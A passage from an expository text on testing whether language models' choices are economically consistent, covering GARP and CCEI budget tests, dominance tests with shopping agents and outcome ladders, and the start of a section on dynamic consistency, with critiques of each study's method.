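A perfect CCEI doesn't guarantee that GARP holds. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, give an example with two purchases of $12 each. At prices (2, 1), a consumer buys (4, 4), when (2, 5) would have cost $9. At prices (1, 2), the consumer buys (2, 5), when (4, 4) would also have cost $12. This violates GARP, but multiplying the budgets by any e below 1 makes (4, 4) unaffordable in the second purchase and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is positive, at 3/24 = 0.125, but it would drop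 straight to zero if a tiny change to the first bundle made it cost slightly over $12 at the second prices. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no index can both avoid such jumps and give a perfect score only to data that satisfy GARP. In practice, a tester can mostly avoid misleading CCEIs of 1. Andrews shows that if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the system always spends its whole budget, a CCEI of 1 almost certainly means that GARP holds.

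### When random choices pass

A high score means little if a system without preferences would also have scored well. In 1987, Bronars proposed checking this by simulating consumers who spend their budgets at random and counting how many violate GARP.

On the two fruit budgets, a random consumer contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of its money on apples on Monday and less than a third on pears on Tuesday. If every division of the budget is equally likely, the chance of a contradiction is 1/3 × 1/3, so 89 per cent of random consumers pass. If the tester had changed only the size of the budget, all would have passed.

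More budgets make the test harder to pass, but more goods make it easier. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure what share of all possible ways of spending the budgets satisfies GARP. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and provided that relative prices keep varying, this share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

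Extending the fruit example shows why. Suppose there are twenty goods, ten at $1 and ten at $2, and the prices swap on the second day, so half the goods double in price and the other half fall by half. A bundle with spending spread evenly over all twenty would cost (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times the budget on the other day, so it would be unaffordable and could not contribute to a contradiction. As with two goods, a bundle is affordable on the other day only if less than a third of the spending is on goods that cost twice as much that day. A third of random consumers meet that condition on a given day when there are two goods, but only about one in fifteen do when there are twenty, because random amounts tend to average out. The chance of a contradiction therefore falls from 11 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

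Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price differences taken from American grocery data. With 10 purchases, random spending satisfied GARP more than 90 per cent of the time once there were nine goods. With 20 purchases, this threshold rose only to 13 goods, and even with 50 purchases, the pass rate was 95 per cent for 20 goods. The pass rate also depends on the choice of budgets. With 25 purchases and 20 goods, it was 60 per cent under a standard experimental design and 99 per cent under the grocery prices.

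This complicates Andrews's proposal to use GARP violations as a training penalty. He notes that an early test of GPT-3.5 used two goods and fairly few budgets, and suggests that the penalty may be more effective in richer settings. Adding budgets should help, but adding many goods could make the test nearly worthless. Using only two goods also limits the test. With two goods, any cycle implies a direct contradiction between two purchases, so the test cannot find a system that is consistent in every pair but cyclic over three bundles. Testers who want to look for longer cycles need at least a third good, and should probably add budgets faster than goods.

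Bronars's check also considers only one way of lacking preferences, which is choosing at random. A program can always spend half its budget on each of two goods without any information about what they are, and it will pass every GARP test, however well designed, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities.

### GPT-3.5 and 100 points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of this kind on a language model, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods, at 25 sets of prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times at a temperature of zero. The design was powerful enough by Bronars's standard, since 99.9 per cent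 of simulated random consumers violated GARP.

| | Risk | Time | Self or stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a violation | 95% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| Average CCEI | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Average CCEI, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| Average CCEI, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| Average CCEI, choice from 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

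GPT-3.5 scored higher than the people who did the same tasks, and raising the temperature to 1 made no significant difference. But its scores fell sharply when the prompt stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", although the budgets were identical. People's scores also fell, but by less. With the original wording, the model consistently bought less of a good when its relative price rose. With the new wording, this relationship nearly vanished for risk and time, and it reversed for payments to oneself or a stranger.

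The drop with 11 options is harder to interpret. Even a consumer with a well-behaved utility function can violate GARP when choosing from only a few points on the budget line. GPT-3.5 also tended to pick the first or last option. Chen and colleagues suggest that it was imitating the phrase "all or nothing", which is common in its training text, but position bias would produce the same choices.

The estimated preferences give another reason for caution. With the original wording, the model's choices in all four versions roughly fit the same utility function, √A + √B, where A and B are the quantities of the two goods. The estimates for people varied much more from one kind of good to another. Dividing the points in the ratio of the exchange rates shown in the prompt would fit that function exactly. If a point buys 4 units of A or 1 unit of B, this rule puts 80 points on A and 20 on B, which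 also maximises √A + √B. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been responding to the numbers in the prompt, largely regardless of whether they stood for tomatoes or a stranger's income. GARP can't distinguish such a rule from a preference about the goods themselves, because choices made by the rule also maximise a utility function and so pass the test.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also used 25 decisions and compared four language models with people and with simulated random consumers. The Llama and Qwen models had lower CCEIs than the other two. Assigning a model a role may also affect its consistency. Chen and colleagues found that adding an age, sex or level of education to the prompt did not affect GPT-3.5's score, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made GARP violations considerably more common.

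### Putting prices on moral answers

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the method to moral opinions. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate, from 0 to 5, their agreement with five statements, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm and that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society.

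The budget restricted the answers a model could give. In one round, twice the first rating plus the other four had to equal 12, so a model could agree more with one statement only by agreeing less with others. Other rounds doubled a different rating or counted some ratings down from 5, for 160 restricted rounds in all. Because language models often make arithmetic mistakes, Seror had them choose from 100 randomly drawn sets of ratings that satisfied the restriction.

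He then compared each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated datasets of random choices. Two models scored above 99 per cent of these datasets, and five more scored above 95 per cent. This comparison deals well with position bias. Several models always chose "Option 1", but because the options were in random order, this was equivalent to choosing at random and earned no credit.

If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed at the 95 per cent level. The chance of seven or more passing would have been only about 0.3 per cent, assuming the models' results are independent. So at least some of the models probably had a consistent tendency, although one or two of the seven may have passed by chance.

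The tendency was weak, however. None of the seven satisfied GARP, and the lowest CCEI among them was 0.333. Removing that model's contradictions would require ignoring every alternative that cost more than a third of the budget. Seror warns that the scores probably understate the models' consistency, because a model's preferred answer may not have been among the 100 offered. This is a reasonable defence of the low scores, but it also means the test can't show how consistent the models are.

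Seror also estimated each model's ideal ratings and found them close to neutral, between 2.2 and 3.06. The design is nearly symmetrical around 2.5, so noisy choices would also tend to produce estimates near the middle. A small Llama model answered 0 to all five questions when it could choose freely, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that it may have been censoring itself in the free answers, but noise in the restricted rounds seems at least as likely an explanation.

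### A prompt in place of a budget

Unlike a shopper, who usually wants what she buys, a language model will never consume the goods it chooses. It can also write down an allocation that exceeds its budget. If the tester discards these invalid answers, the test covers only prompts where the model stayed within budget. If the tester prevents them by supplying a menu, Afriat's theorem no longer applies exactly, because the menu omits most of the allocations the budget allows.

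The assumption that more is better also needs a justification. A tester can justify it for shoppers because they can give away or throw out what they don't want. For a model, the justification comes from the role that the prompt assigns, such as a human decision maker who would like more money. Andrews therefore recommends keeping the role fixed within each set of questions and checking consistency only within that set, since there is no obvious reason why an economist and a grocery shopper should have the same preferences. A pass then shows that the model plays one role consistently, but it is little evidence about other roles.

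Most requests to a language model don't involve a budget. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that these tests treat the prompt as a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle, whereas the theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets. Rawat considers the tests useful for diagnosing a trained system, but not evidence of a stable utility function, because the results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

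Bradley–Terry reward models cannot represent cyclic preferences. Some newer training methods drop that restriction and treat the language model as a player in a game, where the aim is to produce responses that people prefer to an opponent's. In March 2026, Rawat found no study that had tested whether models trained this way satisfy GARP, and Andrews, who reviewed the existing tests in August, doesn't list one either. It therefore remains unknown whether training that allows for cyclic preferences makes a model's own choices under a budget less consistent.

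## Testing dominance

Budget tests assume that more of a good is always better. A dominance test checks this kind of assumption directly. It offers a system two options, one better in some respect and worse in none, and records which one the system picks. A single answer can reveal a violation, whereas detecting a cycle of preferences takes at least three. But the tester must know in advance which option is better, and what counts as better differs for products, gambles and portfolios.

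### Four kinds of dominance

| Kind | A dominates B if |
|---|---|
| Attribute-wise | A is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one |
| State-by-state | A pays at least as much as B however events turn out, and more in at least one case |
| First-order stochastic | For every amount x, A is at least as likely as B to pay x or more, and for some x it is more likely |
| Mean-risk | A has a higher average payoff and a smaller spread |

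The ring road dominated the back road attribute by attribute. State-by-state dominance applies the same idea to gambles by treating each possible event as an attribute. Suppose gamble A pays $10 on heads and $5 on tails, and gamble B pays $9 on heads and $4 on tails. A pays more either way, so it dominates B state by state.

If B pays $4 on heads and $9 on tails instead, B is better on tails, so A no longer dominates it state by state. But B still offers an even chance of $9 or $4, so for any given amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more. A therefore first-order stochastically dominates B, and any agent that cares only about money and always prefers more of it gets a higher expected utility from A.

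Mean-risk dominance compares options only by their mean and a measure of risk, and it doesn't imply first-order stochastic dominance. For example, suppose an agent can choose between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $4 with probability 0.99 and $100 with probability 0.01. The gamble's mean is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 100 = $4.96, and its standard deviation is about $9.55. The sure $5 dominates the gamble in the mean-risk sense because it has a higher mean and no spread, but it doesn't dominate stochastically because only the gamble can pay $100. An agent whose utility is the square of the payoff values the sure $5 at 25 and the gamble at about 116, so it can take the gamble without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

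The implication also fails in the other direction. A coin toss between $1 and $100 stochastically dominates a sure $1, because it never pays less, but it has a larger spread. An agent that dislikes spread enough would take the sure dollar. The utility function that Buchanan and Foster fitted to their twelve models can also violate dominance. It gives a return of x per cent a utility of x − βx², which falls once x exceeds 1/(2β). With the estimate for Ministral 3, β = 0.0114, the peak is at about 44 per cent, so the formula ranks a sure return of 60 per cent below a sure return of 30 per cent. This defect of the formula at high returns doesn't show that the language model would choose the 30 per cent.

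Buchanan and Foster write that their models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance", but they tested only mean-risk dominance. If returns are normally distributed, a portfolio with a higher mean and a lower standard deviation than another never first-order dominates it, because the riskier portfolio is more likely to produce a very high return. With a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, the chance of a return above 50 per cent is about 0.003 per cent. With a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 20, it is about 1.8 per cent. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that a risk-seeking agent could rationally choose the riskier portfolio. Their result therefore supports only the narrower claim that the models prefer higher returns and lower risk.

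### Where the ordering comes from

A dominance test needs an ordering of the options that comes from outside the system. A transitivity test doesn't, because any ranking without a cycle passes, whichever option is actually better. The ordering is easy to establish when the options are numbers. Once we agree that cheaper is better, for example, a price of $12 is better than one of $15. It is rarely as clear which option is better when they are described in prose.

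Ajayi and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for outcomes they could make gradually better or worse. They started with 510 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used in 2025 to study language models' values. They dropped a 20 per cent rise in the number of Hindus, because neither more nor fewer is plainly preferable, and the introduction of a flat income tax, because it either happens or doesn't. They also dropped gifts of money from $1 to $100 million, because these differed only in amount. This removed some of the clearest orderings in the set, since few people would dispute that $10 is better than $5. After these and other exclusions, 146 outcomes remained.

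### Cheaper or better-rated products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested attribute-wise dominance in a mock online shop. A language model saw a screenshot of eight product listings and had to buy one for a typical person. In one set of trials, the listings were identical except that one was cheaper. In another set, the only difference was that one listing had a slightly higher average rating. A model that chose at random would pick a worse listing 87.5 per cent of the time.

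The models were all from 2024 and 2025, and many failed when the difference between products was small. With a 1 per cent discount, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25 per cent. GPT-4.1 failed about 9 per cent of the time when one price was only slightly lower. A 10 per cent discount produced far fewer failures. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so 28.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 71.7 per cent.

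A listing's position may explain some of these failures. In a separate experiment that varied prices, ratings and positions, being in the top row multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.8 for GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. The effects also persisted when the models received the listings as text, so misreading a picture isn't the only cause. Still, a model that misses a 1 per cent discount may have misread the price rather than preferred to pay more.

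*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents and found that price mattered much more when the products had the same rating. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93.2 percentage points. This is close to a dominance test, but the products could differ in other ways, so choosing the more expensive one would not necessarily violate dominance.

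### Ladders of outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues built ladders for outcomes described in prose. A ladder consists of seven versions of one outcome, ordered from least to most desirable, with the original at step 4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the three worse and three better versions, varying one property in quality or magnitude rather than in number. For example, it could turn a poor generator into an excellent one, but not one generator into five. Human reviewers then picked out 35 ladders for revision.

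Another language model, GPT-5.5, checked all 146 ladders in three ways:

- It compared every pair of steps in both orders. The researchers kept a ladder if at least 95 per cent of the 42 answers favoured the better step, and 123 passed.
- It judged ten times, for each pair of neighbouring steps, whether only the intended property had changed. Nine ladders passed on every step, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones.
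- It put the seven steps in order after the researchers had shuffled them. It recovered the exact order for 109 ladders.

A hundred ladders remained after all three checks. The outside ordering therefore came mostly from two language models, with some human review. Only nine ladders passed the second check outright, so at least 91 of the final hundred may contain steps that differ in more than the intended property.

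In the main experiment, a model compared each step with the same 30 statements about other subjects. It answered each question 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of zero. This took 420,000 queries for each of 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two configurations. For each ladder and comparison statement, the win rates at the seven steps form a curve. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

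The models also compared the steps of each ladder directly with one another. Each cell in the table gives the figure with reasoning off, then with reasoning on. The last column gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Direct comparisons correct (%) | Curves that never fall (%) | Curves with a rising trend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 / 98.2 | 76.0 / 80.1 | 63.5 / 58.0 |
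| GLM-4.5 | 98.6 / 97.5 | 79.5 / 70.7 | 79.1 / 75.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7 / 94.2 | 71.9 / 74.0 | 89.6 / 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4 / 99.2 | 54.1 / 74.3 | 82.3 / 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 77.2 / 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8 / 98.5 | 25.3 / 58.2 | 86.1 / 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95.9 / – | 60.0 / – | 81.5 / – |
| Mistral Small | – / 98.9 | – / 59.8 | – / 84.0 |
| Ministral (3B) | 90.8 / – | 58.2 / – | 83.6 / – |
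| GLM-4.5 base | – / – | 10.1 / – | 87.4 / – |

On average, the models chose the better step in 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons, but only 59.5 per cent of their curves never fell. The share of curves that never fell ranged from 10.1 per cent for the GLM-4.5 base model, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models are substantially less coherent than earlier work suggested.

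The gap between 97.3 and 59.5 per cent exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is a percentage of single answers and the second is a percentage of whole curves. A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If every step were equally likely to hold and the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that each step held 91.7 per cent of the time. The direct comparisons also score lower when one mistake fails a whole ladder. The fifteen configurations with direct results got all 42 answers right on 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54 per cent. The models are probably still less consistent when they compare the steps with other outcomes, but the difference is much smaller than the original gap suggests.

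Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning off, the average pass rate was 68 per cent for ladders about life and species and 38 per cent for those about personal freedom. With reasoning on, the rates were 89 and 39 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that scores varied because models reproduce disagreements in their training text, arguing that general imprecision would have affected all subjects equally. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, compared with 29 about American politics, so a few badly written steps could produce the same pattern.

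### What a falling curve violates

Suppose a model prefers step 5 of a ladder to step 4, and step 4 to an unrelated outcome B. Transitivity then requires it to prefer step 5 to B, so if it prefers B to step 5, its preferences form a cycle. If the model instead preferred step 4 to step 5, the same answers about B would violate dominance without forming a cycle. A fall in the curve shows that at least one of the two conditions has failed, but not which one.

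The direct comparisons help to separate them. The models nearly always prefer the better step when they see both, so most falls are probably failures of transitivity. The comparisons also make the second check on the ladders less important, because transitivity applies whatever a model's reason for preferring step 5 to step 4, even if the reason is an unintended difference between them.

A fall in the win rate can violate strong stochastic transitivity (SST) without producing a full cycle. If step 4 beats B 90 per cent of the time and step 5 beats B only 80 per cent of the time, the model still usually prefers both steps to B. But since step 5 beats step 4 and step 4 beats B, under SST step 5 should beat B at least 90 per cent of the time. The same reasoning works when B usually wins. If B beats step 4 60 per cent of the time and step 5 70 per cent of the time, then B should beat step 4 at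 least 70 per cent of the time, because B beats step 5 and step 5 beats step 4. Any fall in the true win rates therefore violates SST, provided that the model prefers the higher step in a direct comparison.

Chawla and colleagues found violations of SST that independent noise around one ranking could not explain. This makes it plausible that some of the falls on ladders are systematic, but it doesn't show how many, because they used mostly different models and a different set of questions.

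### Noise, ties and zero temperature

A model is very unlikely to pass the ladder test by chance if no two win rates are equal. If the property made no difference and the seven rates varied only through independent noise, the rates would rise at every step in only one of their 7! = 5,040 possible orders. The expected pass rate would then be 0.02 per cent, and even the base model's 10.1 per cent is about 500 times that.

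Ties make the test easier, because a curve that stays level also passes. At zero temperature, answers hardly vary between repeats, so most win rates should be close to 1 (if the model picks the ladder step in both orders), 0 (if it picks the other statement in both) or 0.5 (if its choice depends on position). If each rate were one of these three values at random, 36 of the 2,187 possible curves (1.6 per cent) would never fall and so would pass. With only the values 0 and 1, 8 of 128 (6.3 per cent) would pass.

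A curve that stays at 1 also passes. This is coherent if even the worst version of the outcome is better than the comparison statement, but it is no evidence that the model responds to the property. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and the lowest share of rising trends, and its average curve was notably flat. At least 80.1 − 58.0 = 22.1 per cent of its curves passed without a significant upward trend. Its first place in the table is therefore partly due to curves that test very little.

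Zero temperature removes most of the sampling noise, which would otherwise make the test far too strict. If a model's true win rate rose from 50 per cent at one step to 60 per cent at the next, and a tester sampled 20 answers at each, the observed rate would still fall about one time in five.

The disadvantage is that 20 nearly identical answers provide little more information than two, one for each order. They can't average out the effect of a badly chosen word, because each step has only one wording. They also make the trend test too lenient. If the win rate is 0.5 at the first six steps and 1 at the seventh, the curve counts as a significant upward trend, with p at about 0.005. But the curve comes from only 14 different prompts, and changing the answer to one of them is enough to create the trend.

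Ajayi and colleagues describe a count of statistically clear reversals and a simulation that would estimate how many falls could be due to noise, but they report results for neither. Two other tests partly answer the question.

Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never changes direction. Its R² is the share of the variation in win rates that this curve explains. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 fail the strict test because of one small fall, but their R² is 0.997. Rates of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1 also fall once, but from 1 to 0, and their R² is about 0.71. The fit here may run either up or down, and even with that freedom, R² for seven random numbers would average at most about 0.53.

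The models' average R² was 0.932. A curve that passes the strict test and isn't flat has an R² of exactly 1. If flat curves also count as 1, the curves that failed average about 0.83, which is between the two examples. So many failures are probably local departures from a curve with a clear overall direction, but on average the departures are too large to be dips of a few percentage points.

The base model is an exception, with an R² of 0.964 but a pass rate of only 10.1 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to curves that run strongly in the wrong direction, which the isotonic fit allows. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own trend test, which detects only upward trends and finds them in 87.4 per cent of the base model's curves. A likelier explanation is that they read this model's answers from its probabilities, which are rarely equal, so even tiny decreases count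 as failures.

The second test checks whether the step number helps to predict new answers. For each ladder, the researchers fitted

P(the model picks step t over statement c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c)))

where α is a starting level, β is the effect of moving up one step and γ_c allows for some comparison statements being harder to beat. They fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the 210 step–statement pairs and predicted the rest. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the formula assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen answer that favoured the ladder step than to one that didn't.

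The average AUC was 0.918. When the researchers shuffled the step numbers and refitted the formula, the average fell to 0.664, which is still above 0.5 because the comparison statements alone help to predict the answers. The real step numbers predicted significantly better than shuffled ones for about 95 per cent of ladders. The test does not check that β is positive, so a model that consistently preferred worse outcomes would also pass. Together with the trend test, however, it shows that win rates depend on the steps and generally rise with them. The formula can predict well overall even if win rates often fall between neighbouring steps, so this test can't show whether those falls are noise.

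### Reasoning on and off

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 32.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard GPT-5.4. Mini scored higher than the larger standard model both with and without reasoning. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, the rate rose by only 4.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron, and it fell by 8.8 for GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues mostly discuss the GPT-5.4 models and note that the pattern may be specific to how OpenAI trained them.

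Even those gains may not reflect better judgment about the steps. The share of curves with a rising trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on, by 12.3 points in GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning may make a model more likely to give the same verdict at every step, so that more curves pass by staying flat. It could also reduce position bias, leaving fewer win rates stuck at 0.5. The published averages can't separate these explanations, but the pass rate for only the curves that change could.

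The amount of reasoning differed too. The researchers limited GPT-5.4's output to 150 or 200 tokens, while most of the other reasoning models could use 3,000. They also discarded answers they couldn't parse, which would include any cut off before the final letter. Comparisons between model families are therefore weaker than comparisons within a family.

### Numbers and words

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a perfect monotonicity score on numerical portfolios for all twelve of its models. Llama 3.1 (8B), which is in both studies, passed every portfolio comparison but only 60 per cent of the ladder curves.

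These results are compatible because the two tests compare different things. The portfolio test shows the better and worse portfolios in the same prompt, so its counterpart in the ladder study is the direct comparison of two steps, where Llama chose correctly 95.9 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster also average over both orders before they check which portfolio is ahead, whereas Ajayi and colleagues count every answer in direct comparisons. An occasional error due to position therefore lowers the ladder score but not the portfolio score.

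To reproduce the ladder curves with portfolios, a tester would compare a series of increasingly good portfolios with one fixed alternative, each in a separate prompt. Buchanan and Foster's continuity test is similar. It compares a third portfolio with points on a path from a worse portfolio to a better one. But it only checks that the model favours the third portfolio at some points and not at others, so a model could get a perfect score even if its curve fell several times. Their fitted utility function explains between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps of the models with published weights. This suggests that most portfolio curves would rise fairly steadily, though many could still fail the strict test because of small dips.

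Numbers probably make the task easier as well. Changing an expected return from 12 to 13 per cent doesn't change the rest of the sentence, while a new step on a ladder usually changes several words, any of which could affect the answer. The two steps may also be hard to tell apart unless the model sees them together. A tester could measure the effect of wording by writing the same ladder in numbers and in prose, then comparing both versions with the same statements. Neither study does this, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from the method. The shopping experiments show that a model can still fail when the options are described in numbers, at least when there are eight options and the difference is small.

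### Dominance between gambles

No published work seems to test directly whether language models' choices respect first-order stochastic dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the concept to rank models by their benchmark results rather than to test their choices. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about dominated strategies in games. One strategy dominates another if it does better whatever the opponent does, which is state-by-state dominance with the opponent's moves as the states. These questions have a correct answer, so they test whether a model can recognise dominance, not whether it respects dominance in its own choices.

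The closest experiment is in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), which mapped Gemma 2 (9B)'s preferences over gambles with three possible outcomes. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose under risk, fit those preferences. Shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one always produces a gamble that dominates the original, so one could use the same map to look for violations of dominance. The paper doesn't count them, and a poor fit to expected utility theory doesn't imply that there are any.

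Budget data can also reveal violations of dominance. Suppose a system can buy two assets, each of which pays $1 per unit in one of two equally likely events. The first costs $2 a unit and the second $1. If the system buys 4 units of the first and 2 of the second, it spends $10 for an even chance of $4 or $2. It could have had the same chances for $8 by buying 2 of the first and 4 of the second. With the remaining $2, it could have bought another half unit of each, which would raise both payoffs. Buying more of the expensive asset than of the cheap one therefore violates first-order stochastic dominance, even though a single purchase can never violate GARP.

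People often make this mistake. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) analyses three experiments in which each person made 25 such choices. On average, participants bought more of the costlier asset in 24 to 34 per cent of them, and fewer than 10 per cent of participants never did so. Among those with a perfect score on the critical cost efficiency index, the rate was still 22 to 36 per cent, so choices can be consistent under a budget and still violate dominance.

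*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a stricter version of Afriat's test for equally likely events, which requires a utility function that increases with every payoff and stays the same when the payoffs are swapped. To apply it, a tester can add a mirror image of each purchase, swapping the two prices and the two quantities, and check the enlarged dataset for violations of GARP. The mirror image of buying (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) is buying (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), and these are the two fruit purchases that violated GARP. A tester could apply this check to existing records of how language models divide money between two risky assets, if the assets are equally likely to pay.

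*From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) describes a program that searches for sets of gambles in which predicted choices contradict expected utility theory. When run on a simulated person who weighted probabilities unevenly, the program found violations of first-order stochastic dominance without being instructed to look for them. For example, someone who treats each 50 per cent chance as if it were 42 per cent would value a coin toss between $100 and $110 at 0.42 × 100 + 0.42 × 110 = $88.20, and would rather have a sure $100. When run on an algorithm trained on people's real choices between gambles, the program found more than 800 contradictions of expected utility theory among gambles with two payoffs. The same search should work on a language model, since it needs only predicted choices, but a tester would have to confirm each violation by asking the model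 directly.

These tests all examine one choice at a time, and an agent can pass every one and still choose a dominated combination. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that evaluate sources of income separately. Suppose one investment pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays $100 on tails and nothing on heads, using the same coin. Together they always pay $100. An agent that evaluates them separately, and whose utility is the square root of the payoff, values each one the same as a sure $25. If it can swap each investment for a sure $30, it will accept both swaps and end up with $60 instead of $100. Ke and Zhang show that evaluating more sources together makes dominance easier to satisfy. A language model asked about each investment in a separate conversation can't evaluate them together unless someone tells it about both.

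## Testing dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency is awkward to test in a language model because it compares a system's preferences at two times, and nothing happens to the model between one prompt and the next. If the prompts are in separate conversations, the model also has no record of what it planned earlier.

### Plans on a decision tree

A decision tree shows an agent's choices and chance events, called choice nodes and chance nodes, in the order they happen. A plan says what to do at every choice node the agent might reach. To test dynamic consistency, the tester compares two plans that differ only from some later node onwards. The tester asks the agent at the start which plan it prefers, and asks again at the later node which continuation it prefers. The answers should agree. The outcome of a chance event on the tree doesn't count as unforeseen, since the agent could plan for it.

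Many experiments instead ask about dates, which can test something other than dynamic consistency. In 2015, the economist Yoram Halevy distinguished three conditions that are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent can have $100 on one day or $110 on the next.

| Question | Day of choosing | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Day 0 | $100 on day 0 or $110 on day 1 |
| Distant | Day 0 | $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31 |
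| Later | Day 30 | $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31 |

Stationarity requires the same answer to Near and Distant, where both payment dates shift but the day of choosing does not. Time invariance requires the same answer to Near and Later, where the payment dates and the day of choosing shift together. Time consistency, which is dynamic consistency applied to dated payments, requires the same answer to Distant and Later, where only the day of choosing shifts. Any two of these conditions imply the third, because together they make all three answers the same.

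No single condition implies another. A tenant whose rent is due on day 30 may prefer $100 on that day to $110 a day late, no matter when she chooses. But she has no bill to pay today, so she would wait until tomorrow for the extra $10. Her preferences are time consistent but not stationary. Another agent might take 5 per cent off the value of a payment for each day of delay when it chooses on day 0, and 15 per cent when it chooses on day 30. Its preferences are stationary on each of those days, but they are not time consistent. On day 0 it prefers the $110, which the extra day's delay reduces to 110 × 0.95 = 104.5, and on day 30 it prefers the $100, because the delay now reduces the $110 to 110 × 0.85 = 93.5.

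### A reversal caused by waiting

The best-known reversals come from hyperbolic discounting. Suppose an agent values a payment of A dollars due in t days at

A / (1 + 0.2t)

| Seen from | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| Day 25 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Day 30 | 100.00 | 91.67 |

On day 0 the agent prefers to wait for the $110. It values the two payments equally on day 25, and after that it prefers the $100. Viewed from day 0, the extra day raises the divisor from 7 to 7.2, which reduces the later payment's value by about 3 per cent. On day 30 it raises the divisor from 1 to 1.2, which reduces that value by about 17 per cent. The agent has learned nothing new and has used the same formula throughout. Its preferences are time invariant, so the inconsistency comes from the failure of stationarity.

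Geometric discounting avoids this. If the agent values a payment at A × δ^t, then the value of the $110 divided by the value of the $100 is

(110 × δ³¹) / (100 × δ³⁰) = 1.1 × δ

on day 0. On day 30 it is (110 × δ) / 100, which is the same number. The agent prefers the $110 on every day if δ is above 0.909, and the $100 on every day if δ is below it.

A tester can easily miss a hyperbolic agent's preference reversal by offering the wrong amounts. Suppose the agent values a payment A due in t days at A/(1 + kt), and chooses between one payment and a larger one a day later, first with 30 days' notice and then when the earlier payment is due. Its preference reverses only if the later payment exceeds the earlier one by a fraction between k/(1 + 30k) and k. If the earlier payment is $100, the difference must be between $2.86 and $20 for k = 0.2, but between 43 and 50 cents for k = 0.005. In the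 second case, a tester who raised the later payment from $100 in one-dollar steps would find no reversal.

### A reversal caused by chance

The other classic reversal involves no delay. An agent has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Otherwise it gets nothing. At the start, planning to take the sure money gives the agent a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives it a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent chance of $4,000.

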